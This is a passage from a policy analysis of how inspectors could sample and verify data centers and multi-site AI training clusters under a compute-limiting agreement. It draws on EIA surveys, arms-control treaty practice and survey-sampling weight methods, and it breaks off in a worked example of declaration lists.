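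| Hardware owner | Oracle | Serial numbers, purchases and transfers |
| Cloud seller | Oracle | Which customer used which server, and when |
| End user | OpenAI | What the job was |

Inspectors would need records from several of these companies. A facility operator can read a hall's electricity meter but may never have seen an invoice for the chips, and an end user knows what it trained but may not know which racks it used.

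The landowner is usually the least informative of the five, but it can have useful legal power. A government that leases out land for a data center can make inspector access a condition of the lease and require the operator to pass that condition on to its tenants. Of the 35 proposals covered in DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*, 17 are for campuses.

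### One hall declared twice, another not at all

Suppose an agreement requires every operator to declare the AI chips in the data centers it operates, but does not define "operator". Two hypothetical buildings each have one hall of 4,000 chips. Alder runs the first building and Birch owns the chips in it. Fir runs the second and Elm owns the chips.

| | Facility operator's reading | Hardware owner's reading | Chips present | Chips declared |
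|---|---|---|---|---|
| First building | Alder runs the building, so it declares 4,000 | Birch runs the servers, so it also declares 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Second building | Fir considers itself only a landlord and declares none | Elm considers itself only a tenant and declares none | 4,000 | 0 |

All four companies have read the rule reasonably. The two mistakes cancel out in the national total, since the companies declare 8,000 chips and 8,000 exist, so inspectors who compared only that total with sales records would find nothing wrong. They would have to compare the figures company by company to notice that Elm had bought 4,000 chips and declared none.

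The sample would also be wrong. The sampling frame would list the hall in the first building twice, which would raise its chance of selection, and the hall in the second building would have no chance of being selected.

An agreement can avoid counting a hall twice by having facility operators and hardware owners file separate forms. The facility operator lists every hall in its buildings, including empty ones, and names the company that rents each. The hardware owner lists its chips by hall, using the operator's hall numbers. Only the operator's form adds halls to the sampling frame, so a hall can't appear twice. A company that runs the building and owns the chips files both forms.

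Inspectors can then match the forms and ask for an explanation when a hall has a tenant but no list of chips, or when a list of chips is for a hall that no operator has reported. Subletting could still cause gaps. Elm might rent a hall from Fir and sublet half of it to a company that Fir has never dealt with, so every tenant would also have to report its subtenants to the operator.

### The case for drawing companies first

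Once the rules assign each hall to one company, inspectors could list companies instead of halls, which would make the list much shorter. Government statisticians identified 196 companies in three American regions with many data centers. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the *Midland Reporter-Telegram*, reports that these companies operate 1,066 data centers. That is an average of 5.4 per company.

Companies also keep central records. Inspectors could ask the head office for every site's chip register as of the same date, along with records of all recent transfers. They could also order the company to stop moving chips between sites until the visits were over.

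Legal responsibility is another advantage. A company can sign a declaration, and a government can fine it if the declaration is false. If the duty applies to the whole company, senior managers cannot easily blame the staff at one site for an error that benefited them.

These advantages do not require inspectors to visit every site a company runs, because they could draw companies first and then draw one data center at random from each. But if every company had the same chance of being drawn, this plan would have the same flaw as drawing one building from each campus regardless of its size. If inspectors drew 20 of the 196 companies, a company's only data center would have a 10.2% chance of selection, while a data center belonging to a company with 40 of them would have a chance of about 0.26%. Inspectors would be least likely to find a forbidden project inside the largest companies, which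 are also the most capable of running one.

Inspectors can correct for this by making a company's chance of selection proportional to its number of sites. A company with 40 sites would then have a 75% chance (20 × 40/1,066), and each of its sites would have a 1.9% chance, the same as any other site on the list. Any company with more than 53 sites would always be in the sample, and inspectors would have to visit more than one of its sites to keep the chances equal.

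For this draw, inspectors need to know only how many sites each company has. After the draw, they could ask just the 20 selected companies for addresses. That would save paperwork, but a selected company could leave its worst site off the list. To prevent this, every company would have to file its full list before the draw, and inspectors could then draw sites directly.

### What American energy surveys found

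The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has tried both approaches to data centers. It had trouble with both, even though it was measuring electricity use and nobody it surveyed had hidden chips to protect.

#### Buildings as the unit

In 2018 EIA ran a pilot as part of its regular survey of commercial buildings. It sampled 50 data centers from a commercial property list, using the building as the unit, and 26% responded. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that statistically valid estimates would require a high-quality frame and industry cooperation.

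The low response shows how little a well-drawn sample achieves if the people in it can decline. At a 26% response rate, the agency would have had to approach about 190 buildings to get 50 answers. A larger sample would not help if those who refused differed from those who answered, and in an inspection the refusals would probably include the violators. Because participation was voluntary, the low response does not show that buildings are the wrong unit.

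The building survey had strict rules about which building a respondent should describe. EIA told people in a leaflet that it had selected their building statistically and that "another building cannot be substituted for yours". In EIA's *2018 CBECS Interview Protocol*, a script for testing the questionnaire, the interviewer first agrees with the respondent which building on a campus they will discuss, and "this building" then refers only to that one. AI inspectors could do the same by putting a building's coordinates and hall numbers in the inspection notice, so that the host could not show them a different building.

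#### Companies as the unit

EIA (2026) took a different approach, announcing voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center in the target region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, the site, servers and cooling.

The companies choose which data center to report on, according to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*, a story first published by *WIRED*. The agency did not tell the magazine whether it had set any rules for choosing.

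Letting companies choose which site to report on can distort the results even if everyone answers honestly. Power usage effectiveness, a measure of a data center's efficiency, is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Suppose a company has five data centers that score 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, for an average of 1.3. It reports on the newest, which has the best meters and a score of 1.1. If all 196 companies have similar sites and make the same choice, the survey's average will also be 1.1, and adding more companies would only make that wrong figure look more precise.

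Selecting companies at random doesn't help inspectors if each company then chooses which of its sites they visit. A company with five sites and a violation at one of them has a 20% chance of being caught if inspectors pick the site at random. If the company picks, the chance is zero, even if inspectors visit every company on the list.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) criticised the pilots for being voluntary, covering only part of the country, and asking for as little as one data center per company. The agency could reasonably defend the pilots because it wanted to test a questionnaire, not estimate national totals. In a letter to Warren, EIA (2026) wrote that the pilot data would not be official statistics and that the rules under which it ran the pilots required them to be voluntary.

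The agency planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September 2026. Voltgrid News looked for results in late November and found none, so it is not yet known whether surveying companies produced a better response than surveying buildings did in 2018.

#### The planned national survey

The agency's letter also described plans for a compulsory national survey. On 27 November 2026 it proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the notice doesn't list the questions or state whether answering will be compulsory. The agency will take comments until 26 January 2027 and intends to run the survey that year.

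The proposal again uses the facility as its unit, but "facility" could mean several things. In its April letter, the agency applied the term to dedicated buildings or "delineated portions" that mainly house servers, with their power and cooling. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the new survey will also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. A tenant could therefore report its hall as a facility, the landlord could report the building that contains it, and a campus manager could report the whole campus.

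The agency expects 1,400 respondents to file one response each, but this estimate does not make clear who should file. Either each facility counts as a respondent, or a company with several facilities files one form for all of them. The three pilot regions alone had 1,066 data centers, though some of these may be below 1 MW. The agency still has time to write instructions that name the company responsible for each hall, which would remove most of the doubt.

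AI inspectors could copy such instructions but probably could not use the answers. The agency would publish the data only in aggregate, under a law that protects confidential statistics. Companies might answer less frankly if they expected their forms to reach an inspectorate.

Companies may sue if they are compelled to cooperate. In *letter to eia re data center transparency*, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites a 1974 law that lets the Energy Information Administration require data from "operating facilities" that consume a lot of energy. But when the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines in 2024, two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive. The agency then halted the survey, Laila Kearney reports. A single landlord or tenant could bring the same kind of lawsuit against an AI inspectorate. Before the first sample is drawn, national law should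 therefore give inspectors a right of access that covers every company with a role in the building.

### One manager and two tenants

The agency's building survey has a useful method for strip malls, the rows of shops that share one building and a car park. The agency asks the mall's manager, who knows the whole building, for an overall picture, and asks a sample of about two tenants for details of what happens inside their shops.

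Sampling could work the same way in a data center with several tenants. The facility operator would report every hall, its tenant and its electricity use. Inspectors would then draw two tenants and compare their chips and records with what they had declared. With six tenants, each would have a one-in-three chance of selection. Inspectors could instead give tenants with more chips a larger chance. They could also wait until they arrived to draw the names, so that the operator could not warn the selected tenants in advance.

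However, while the agency can learn about similar shops elsewhere from one tenant's shop, inspectors can't learn from one tenant's clean records whether there is a violation next door. Sampling two of the six tenants is enough to estimate how many companies keep accurate records. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to look at least briefly into all six halls and save the detailed checks for the two sampled tenants.

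The operator's report also needs an outside check, since an operator may want to protect a valuable customer. The energy agency asks energy suppliers for the monthly consumption of most buildings in its survey, according to EIA's *2018 CBECS Supporting Statement A* (2019). Inspectors could likewise compare the total from the halls' meters with the grid company's figure for the building. If the halls add up to 30 MW and the building uses 40 MW, there may be equipment in a room the operator did not list.

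EIA warns that its building survey and its supplier data can classify the same place differently. A supplier may count a large data center as an industrial customer because it buys so much power, while the building survey goes by what people do there. Matching the two sets of records by meter number or address would be more reliable than matching them by category. Supplier records may soon improve, since 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of the electricity industry.

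### Military units and the bases they share

Arms inspectors have dealt with several owners on one site before. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Many of these belonged to armies stationed abroad, such as the American tanks on bases in West Germany. Russia left the treaty in 2023, but the treaty's rules are still a detailed example of how to inspect shared sites.

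The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* uses two separate terms for what inspectors select and where they go:

- An **object of verification** is usually a military unit that holds weapons the treaty limits, such as a brigade, an air regiment or a battalion based on its own. Some storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields also count.
- A **declared site** is the ground that contains one or more of these objects. It includes everything within the outer boundary, as well as associated areas such as firing ranges, repair yards and railway loading points where the weapons are routinely present.

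Inspectors choose an object, and each object they inspect counts as one inspection, even if several are on the same base. A simple shared base might look like this:

```
DECLARED SITE: one base inside one outer boundary

  brigade of the host state            object 1
  regiment of a foreign state          object 2
  shared repair yard, roads, rail ramp common area
```

Units of different states are always separate objects, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary. Inspectors who select object 2 can examine the foreign regiment and the common area, but they cannot search the parts of the base that belong only to object 1 during the same inspection.

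#### Who accompanies the inspectors

The protocol calls a state with forces abroad a stationing state. During an inspection of its weapons, the stationing state takes over the inspected state's rights and duties for those weapons, while the host state remains responsible for the rest of the site. The escort team includes people from both states, unless they agree otherwise. The United States had no territory in the area that the treaty covered, so it was only ever a stationing state. A company that owns chips but no buildings would be in a similar position.

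The protocol also covers buildings that one state lends to another. Inspectors may enter such a building only when the escort team includes a representative of the state using it. This protects that state but could also let it delay a search by sending nobody. Among governments, the general duty to facilitate inspections and the ban on refusing one at a declared site limit that risk.

#### Counting each unit once

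Larger army units contain smaller ones, so a list of units could easily count the same tanks several times. The protocol prevents this with two kinds of clause.

The first applies to places. An airfield or training establishment counts as an object only if it does "not otherwise" contain one. If an air regiment is based at an airfield, the regiment is the object and the airfield is not counted separately.

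The second applies to the chain of command. A division, which is larger than a brigade, is normally not an object because its brigades are already listed. It becomes one only if it has no brigades or regiments and small units holding limited weapons report directly to it. In the American commentary's example, a division has one regiment and several independent companies of soldiers, and only the regiment is an object. The companies are not listed separately, but inspectors can examine them as part of the common area if they share a base with another object.

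Another rule lets states combine units. Battalions of the same brigade normally count as separate objects if they are based separately. But if they are within 15 km of each other or of the brigade's headquarters, their state may treat them as part of the brigade, so a brigade spread over several bases can be one object. Combining units this way could reduce the number of inspections a state had to accept, because that number depended on how many objects it had.

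Tanks held by naval infantry counted towards the treaty's limits, but naval infantry units were not on the list of objects. Inspectors could therefore reach those tanks only through a challenge inspection, which the state could refuse.

#### Which doors inspectors can open

Inspectors have broad but not complete access to the object and the common areas. The inspected state can designate equipment, a structure or a location as a sensitive point, where its escorts may delay, limit or refuse access. The treaty also lets escorts keep inspectors out of rooms whose only entrances are personnel doors up to two metres wide. A tank can't fit through a door that size, so there is little reason to inspect the room. A team can spend up to 48 hours at a declared site.

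### From a shared base to a shared campus

A campus with several companies could use the same two layers. The campus would be the declared site, and each company's halls would be an object. Loading docks, corridors, spare-parts stores and empty halls would be common areas. The facility operator would have the host state's role, and each hardware owner that of a stationing state.

Suppose 40 campuses have one company each and ten have four each, making 80 objects on 50 campuses. If inspectors draw eight objects at random, each company's presence at a campus has a 10% chance of selection, whether or not the company shares the campus. A campus with four companies has about a 35% chance of at least one visit. Drawing objects this way would suit an inspectorate that wanted to check each company's records equally often. It would also stop a company from reducing its chance of inspection by moving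 to a shared campus.

The clauses against double counting carry over well. An agreement could count a building as the landlord's object only for halls that no tenant occupies, just as an airfield counts only if no unit on it is already an object. Empty halls would then stay on the list under the landlord's name. The rule for common areas also carries over, but it should include the loading dock. Inspectors should have access to the dock whichever company they have drawn, because chips are likely to pass through it when they arrive or leave.

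But the treaty's limits on access depend on the size of the weapons. Inspectors can ignore rooms with narrow doors because tanks cannot fit through them. A person can carry AI chips through a narrow door, so in a compute inspection those rooms would be among the first places to check. If inspectors could enter only the selected company's halls, a violator could also move its undeclared chips into a neighbour's hall after the team arrived at the site but before it got inside.

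The right to refuse access at sensitive points should also be narrower. A company has good reasons to hide customers' data, what is on its screens and perhaps its network layout. It could cover these or switch off the screens. But it should not be able to declare a whole hall sensitive, since a hall is large enough to hold everything inspectors are looking for.

Companies are also less stable than armies, because a hardware owner can sell its chips to a neighbour overnight without moving any racks, whereas a brigade does not usually change nationality. If ownership defines the objects, a sale after the draw could remove the selected object from the site. The agreement would therefore have to fix ownership on the same day as the campus boundaries. It should also not give companies an equivalent of the 15 km option, because they could use it to combine or separate their sites to avoid visits.

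Finally, stationing states were bound by a treaty they had signed, but a tenant's duty to admit inspectors would have to come from the law of the country where the building stands. An inspectorate that selected a company with sites abroad might therefore have the right to visit only some of the company's buildings.

For most inspections, it is therefore safer to draw the campus or building and organise the visit around the companies inside. The operator should open the gates, common areas and empty halls at once. Before they begin counting, inspectors should watch the exits and the doors between halls. A representative of each tenant could then accompany them in that tenant's hall.

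If a tenant has no staff nearby and its representative has not arrived within, say, two hours, the operator should open the hall and stay with the inspectors while they count the chips. The lease can authorise this in advance, and the operator will usually already have access because it must be able to reach the hall in a fire. If a tenant has changed the locks or its guards refuse entry, inspectors should record the tenant's chips as unverified. They should not accept another hall as a substitute, since that would let the tenant choose the sample.

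## Training clusters that span several sites

A developer can spread one training run over several campuses, so inspectors who look into every company's hall at a shared campus may still see only part of the run. If an agreement limits training, inspectors might therefore prefer to list groups of chips that work together, even if the chips are at different sites.

### How far apart the chips can be

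In November 2025 Microsoft announced a direct connection between two of its Fairwater AI data centers, in Wisconsin and Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network with 120,000 miles of dedicated optical fibre and a plan to connect more sites. Microsoft spread the work over distant sites because of the availability of land and power.

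According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a Fairwater site can have hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips on a single network, with 800 gigabits per second from chip to chip. Neither announcement gives the capacity of the link between the two states or names a model that Microsoft trained in both. A round trip between them takes at least 11 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre.

Google has trained across data centers for longer. It trained Gemini Ultra by combining large groups of TPUs in multiple data centers (*Gemini*, 2023). According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google trained a later model on multiple groups of 8,960 chips each, so the run used at least 17,920 chips. The distance between data centers didn't slow the run much, if at all. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run made 93% of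 the progress it would have made without failures and recovery time.

Google has not published how far apart these data centers were, and they may have been close together. If so, that may explain why Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said in 2025 that nobody had really run into the problem of training across multiple regions yet. SemiAnalysis treats Google's linked campuses as single training supercomputers, but datacenterrichness notes that the campuses also run ordinary cloud work.

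*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a training system tested on 98,000 GPUs and states that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. Meta's buildings are near each other, but the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack.

Smaller companies can now buy such a connection. In October 2026 WhiteFiber began selling a system that joins two data centers 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by one of the suppliers, gives the connection's capacity as 136,000 Gbit/s and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds.

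Training can also work over much slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing internet links between data centers can roughly provide. Each site works alone for longer before exchanging updates. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. The model was far smaller than those Meta's system is for, which use at least 70 billion parameters at a time.

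A training cluster can also span countries and operators. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three public supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. The three do not share a file system or a network.

There seems to be no public count of multi-site training runs, so it is hard to tell how common they are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that labs trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 in several data centers, and predicts that power shortages will make the practice more common. It is probably now routine for the largest runs to span more than one building. There is much less public evidence of frontier models being trained across sites hundreds of kilometers apart, though Microsoft has built a network for this.

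### The case for listing clusters

A limit on training applies to the whole run, even when the run spans several sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a company divides a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations equally among four sites. Each site does 7.5 × 10²³, which is under the limit. Inspectors who compared each site's total with the limit would find no violation, although the run is three times the limit.

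The part of a training job in one building can also look like a complete job. Meta's system keeps each of several copies of the model within one building, or a section of it, and trains each copy on its own share of the data. After every step, the copies exchange gradients (the calculated adjustments to the model) so that they all change in the same way. An inspector in one building would therefore see a whole model being trained on a modest number of chips. The main sign of the other buildings would be gradient traffic in and out, and Google's low-bandwidth method would produce far less of it.

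If the inspectors had drawn the cluster, they would know from the start that the four sites belonged together and could compare their total operations with the limit. A list of clusters would also save them from visiting buildings used only to answer users' questions. Both advantages depend on having a workable written definition of a cluster.

### A definition written for monitoring

The most precise definition so far is the covered chip cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its threshold of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as computing capacity. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their servers totals more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they run workloads together.

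Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each qualify if they are in the same building. A single rack of 72 newer NVIDIA chips also qualifies.

The numbers follow from the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring of training runs begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000, so few hobbyists would own that many. The bandwidth figure is higher than internet connections outside data centers provide, so chips in private homes would not count as one cluster by accident.

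Scher and colleagues wrote the definition to determine which chips a state must put in declared facilities and open to monitoring, not to produce a list for sampling. A broad definition does little harm for that purpose. Microsoft's chips in Wisconsin and Atlanta would need monitoring whether they formed one covered cluster or two. Google's four-region experiment used links far below 25 Gbit/s, but any region with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be a covered cluster by itself.

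In a sample, the number of clusters determines the chance that inspectors go to Wisconsin. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. This rule is sensible for a cluster in one place, but its meaning is unclear for a cluster in two states.

### Can a whole company become one cluster?

The bandwidth test causes the most trouble on a cloud company's network. Its threshold is very low for a data center. One chip at a Fairwater site has 32 times the threshold bandwidth, and WhiteFiber's link has more than 5,000 times the threshold. Because the test adds up the bandwidth between all the servers, almost any two of a company's large data centers would pass it.

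The draft does not specify whether links can form a chain, as nearby buildings can under a distance rule. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites to each other, to its older AI supercomputers and to the rest of its Azure data centers. The result depends on how one reads the definition:

| Reading | What Microsoft's sites become |
|---|---|
| Same place only | Wisconsin and Atlanta are separate clusters |
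| Fast direct links, without chains | Overlapping clusters, with some sites in several of them |
| Fast links, with chains | One cluster, possibly with every AI chip in Azure |
| Shared workloads only | One cluster during a joint job, separate clusters after it |

Since chips have to pass only one of the three tests, the broadest reading would normally apply. The sampling frame would then have one entry for each company with its own network, such as Microsoft or Google. These clusters would be the same units as operators, with the same drawbacks. A fast link between two cloud companies would even merge them into a single cluster.

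Drafters could tighten the definition by raising the threshold, or by counting only links that a company reserves for traffic between AI chips. A higher threshold would separate most ordinary cloud data centers from Fairwater and presumably keep the two Fairwater sites together, but it would miss training that needs only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. No single bandwidth can separate sites that train together from sites that don't, because sites can train together over a slow link or have a fast one that they never use for training.

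The shared-workload test most closely matches what a limit on training is meant to restrict, but it makes the list of clusters depend on what the chips are running on the day someone compiles it.

### Why the list would not hold still

Companies form and dissolve clusters with software. Google's newest training system is built from racks of 64 chips, and optical switches can connect any racks within a group of 9,216 chips. The group can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each at once, with 16 racks left as spares. Jouppi and colleagues explain that older systems needed a block of adjacent idle chips for each job, whereas the scheduling software can now pick any free racks. The switches change a connection in milliseconds. If an inspector samples "the cluster in racks 1 to 32", those racks could be running parts of four different jobs by the time the inspector arrives.

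The hardware in a training cluster also changes during a run. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Under their method, the copy of the model that uses the faulty part drops out and rejoins later, while the other copies keep training. At that rate, parts of the cluster would leave and return about 80 times a day. On the three public supercomputers, whole sites could join late or leave on schedule.

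Some training jobs have no obvious boundary. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a training program adjusts the model according to how good they are. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 GPUs in one data center adjusted the model and eight GPUs in a second data center produced the answers. The test included the second group because companies often have spare capacity for running models in another building. If each GPU counted as one H100, neither group would exceed the draft's threshold of 16, but the two together would. Whether the eight GPUs belong to the training cluster depends on how the cluster is defined, and the company could add or release such chips at any time.

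Clusters can also share sites. Microsoft's network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI researchers and the Copilot assistant, and the company moves work among sites to keep its chips in use. A site could therefore be part of three clusters in one week.

Only the operator is likely to know which sites and chips make up a training cluster. Satellite images can show a new building in Atlanta, but not which chips in Wisconsin are working with it. Inspectors would have to ask the company for its list of clusters, and a company hiding a training run would leave out the cluster it used.

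### Drawing sites and following the links

Inspectors can still reach a cluster through a sampled site by asking which large training jobs ran there during a fixed period, such as the past 90 days, and where else each job ran.

Survey statisticians call this indirect sampling. Pierre Lavallée of Statistics Canada describes the problem in *Correcting for Non-Response in Indirect Sampling* (2001). A statistician wants to study one population but has a list only of another, related population. For example, someone who wants to survey children but has only a list of adults can sample adults and interview their children.

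A child with two parents on the list has twice as many chances of selection as a child with one, so children with two parents would count for too much if the statistician ignored this. A cluster on four sites likewise has four chances of selection.

The American statistician Monroe Sirken worked on the same problem in the 1970s, in surveys where several households could report the same event. A relative's illness is an example, if the survey lets people report on relatives who live elsewhere. His multiplicity estimator divides each report by the number of households that could have made it. A counting rule has to specify in advance which households those are. Ayhan, who reviews this work, notes that the estimate is unbiased when people correctly report the number of links. (An unbiased estimate is one that would be right on average over many samples.)

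For training clusters, the counting rule has to specify when a site is part of a job. It could include any site that did at least 1% of the job's operations, counting the generation of answers for reinforcement learning. That would make it clear whether the eight GPUs in the TensorHub test were part of the job.

Lavallée's generalised weight share method, which he introduced in 1995 for household surveys that follow people over several years, extends the idea to sites with unequal chances of selection. In any sample, a site with a 20% chance of selection normally gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because it stands for five sites like it. To give a cluster its weight, inspectors:

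1. add up the weights of the sampled sites that took part in the cluster;
2. count all the sites on the list that took part, sampled or not;
3. divide the sum by the count.

If L is the number of participating sites on the list and πⱼ is the inclusion probability of site j, then

cluster weight = (1/L) × the sum of 1/πⱼ over the participating sites in the sample.

As Insee, the French statistics institute, emphasises, the count in step 2 has to cover the whole list, not just the sites in the sample.

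### A cluster on four sites

Suppose a training cluster uses four sites, and each has a 0.2 chance of selection. Every participating site in the sample adds 5/4 = 1.25 to the cluster's weight. If the draws are independent, the possible results are:

| Participating sites in the sample | Probability | Cluster weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 3.75 |
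| 4 | 0.002 | 5.00 |

The average weight over many samples is 4 × 0.2 × 1.25 = 1, so the cluster counts once on average. This holds for any number of sites L and any inclusion probabilities above zero. Site j enters the sample with probability πⱼ and then adds 1/(Lπⱼ), so it adds 1/L on average, and the L sites together add 1.

The chance that the sample includes at least one of the four sites is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, compared with 0.20 for a cluster on a single site. If inspectors drew exactly 12 sites from a list of 60, the chance for the four-site cluster would be 0.60, because the draws would not be quite independent. Spreading a run over more sites therefore makes inspectors more likely to visit one of them. As long as they can recognise the run when they get there, spreading makes it easier to detect, whereas it makes a run harder to detect when each building is checked against the limit.

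The weights matter when inspectors want to estimate how many clusters a state has, or how many break a rule. Suppose four of the 12 sampled sites lead to three clusters, X, Y and Z:

```
SITES (on the list)          CLUSTERS (found through the sites)

  site 1   drawn      ----   X
  site 2              ----   X
  site 3              ----   X
  site 4              ----   X

  site 5   drawn      ----   Y

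  site 6   drawn      ----   Z
  site 7   drawn      ----   Z
```

X gets a weight of 5/4 = 1.25. Y has one site, so its weight is 5. Z has two sites, both in the sample, so its weight is (5 + 5)/2 = 5. The estimate for the whole state is 11.25 clusters. If inspectors had counted five clusters for every sampled site that led them to a cluster, they would have estimated 20, because they would have counted clusters on several sites several times.

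An estimate from so few clusters is rough, and Lavallée's method does not always give the most precise result. Inspectors could instead give any cluster they find a weight of 1/0.59 = 1.69, which varies less from sample to sample. But they would then need to know the inclusion probability of every site in the cluster, while Lavallée's method requires it only for the sites in the sample.

### Sharing the weight unequally

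Equal shares work badly if some sites are much more likely than others to be in the sample. In *Indirect sampling applied to skewed populations*, Lavallée warns that the estimates can then vary widely, and adjusts the weights to reduce this variation while keeping the method unbiased. *Incidence weighting estimation under bipartite incidence graph sampling* (2020) reports simulations in which unequal weights easily outperformed equal ones.

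This matters for AI because inspectors have good reason to visit the largest campuses every time. Suppose a cluster uses one large campus, which is always in the sample, and three smaller sites, which each have a 0.2 chance of selection. With equal shares, the large campus adds 0.25 to the cluster's weight and each small site in the sample adds 1.25, so the weight ranges from 0.25 to 4. If the large campus gets the whole share, the weight is always 1. Inspectors would still act on anything they found at the small sites, but it would not change the count. The shares must add up to 1, and inspectors should fix the rule for setting them before the draw.

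### How much travel this adds

Visiting every site linked to a sampled one could far exceed the inspection budget. If each of 12 sampled sites led to three others, the inspectors might have to visit 48. They can instead use records to get the number of participating sites, which is all they need to calculate the cluster's weight, and the number of operations performed at each site, which they need to check the limit on training.

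To check those records, inspectors could draw one linked site at random and visit it at short notice. For Microsoft, a team in Atlanta would ask for the job's records from both Georgia and Wisconsin while a second team was ready to travel to Wisconsin. The operator would not know beforehand which linked site the inspectors would visit.

Some links will lead to sites that inspectors have no right to visit. If a job runs in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, but only the two European states have joined the agreement, the American site is not on the list, and inspectors should leave it out of the count in step 2. If each European site has a 0.2 chance of being selected, the average weight is 2 × 0.2 × 5/2 = 1. If inspectors divided by three instead, the average would be 0.67, and they would underestimate the number of clusters. The American site's operations still count towards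 the limit, so the company would have to supply evidence of them.

### What happens if a company conceals a link

In the four-site example, concealment could go wrong for the inspectors in several ways.

**The company names too few sites.** All four sites report the job, but the company claims that it used only two. Inspectors divide each sampled site's weight of 5 by two instead of four, so each sampled site adds 2.5. The cluster's average weight is then 4 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 2, which means it is counted twice on average. Lavallée warns of this overestimate and sees no "miracle" solution. Statisticians can model the missing links. Two of them did this in a survey of homeless people by assuming that people's habits were regular. That may work when people forget links, but a company doesn't hide them at random.

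**The company presents one job as four.** At each site, inspectors find what looks like an independent job of 7.5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the limit. They reach at least one of the sites in 59% of samples but detect no violation, so 0.59 is the detection probability only if inspectors always recognise that the jobs are linked. If each visit had a 50% chance of revealing the link, the detection probability would be 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

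If one site is missing from the list, inspectors cannot select it, so the chance of reaching the cluster falls to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. If the company also hides that site's share of the work, the run appears to have used 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That total would still exceed the limit, but a smaller violation might appear to be within it.

The second kind of concealment is the most dangerous, because it defeats the check on training even when every site is on the list. So inspectors need evidence of links that does not come from the company's own account of its jobs. The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would include the connections between a cluster's chips, which inspectors could compare with the cables they find. Fibre companies may also have records. For example, WhiteFiber's link uses 12 strands of fibre from the network company Zayo. Such records would not reveal a training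 run that used ordinary internet connections.

The saved models could be better evidence. In conventional training, the copies at different sites are identical after each exchange of gradients. If a company had to store digital fingerprints of its saved models, inspectors could compare them across jobs. Two supposedly separate jobs with the same fingerprint at the same step would almost certainly be one run. A company could make the fingerprints differ by changing a few numbers in one copy before saving it, so inspectors would sometimes need to compare the models themselves. With methods that exchange updates less often, the copies can differ between exchanges, so inspectors would have to compare copies saved just after an exchange.

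Power use might also help identify sites that are training a model together. Microsoft reports that large training jobs make a data center's power consumption rise and fall, so two sites whose consumption rose and fell together for weeks would merit closer inspection. But Microsoft is already smoothing these swings to protect the grid, using batteries and giving the chips extra work when their load drops. Steady power use would therefore not show that two sites were working separately.

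## From declarations to a first-stage list: a worked example

Suppose an invented country has joined an agreement on AI chips. It has 600,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors can make four visits there this year. The chips are in four groups:

- Campus A has 400,000, in eight equal buildings with one operator.
- Campus B has 90,000, in three buildings. Two companies, Birch and Elm, each own some of the chips.
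- Cloud region C has 60,000, in three buildings on separate sites, with 20,000 in each.
- Group D consists of 20 small halls in different towns, with 2,500 in each.

### The raw list

The country's declarations contain 24 entries.

| Group | Entries | Declared | Actual | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 400,000 | 400,000 | Two thirds of all capacity is on one line |
| B | 2 | 180,000 | 90,000 | Birch and Elm each declared the whole campus |
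| C | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | The entry names a region, which inspectors cannot visit as one place |
| D | 20 | 50,000 | 50,000 | A twelfth of the capacity takes up most of the list |
| Total | 24 | 690,000 | 600,000 | |

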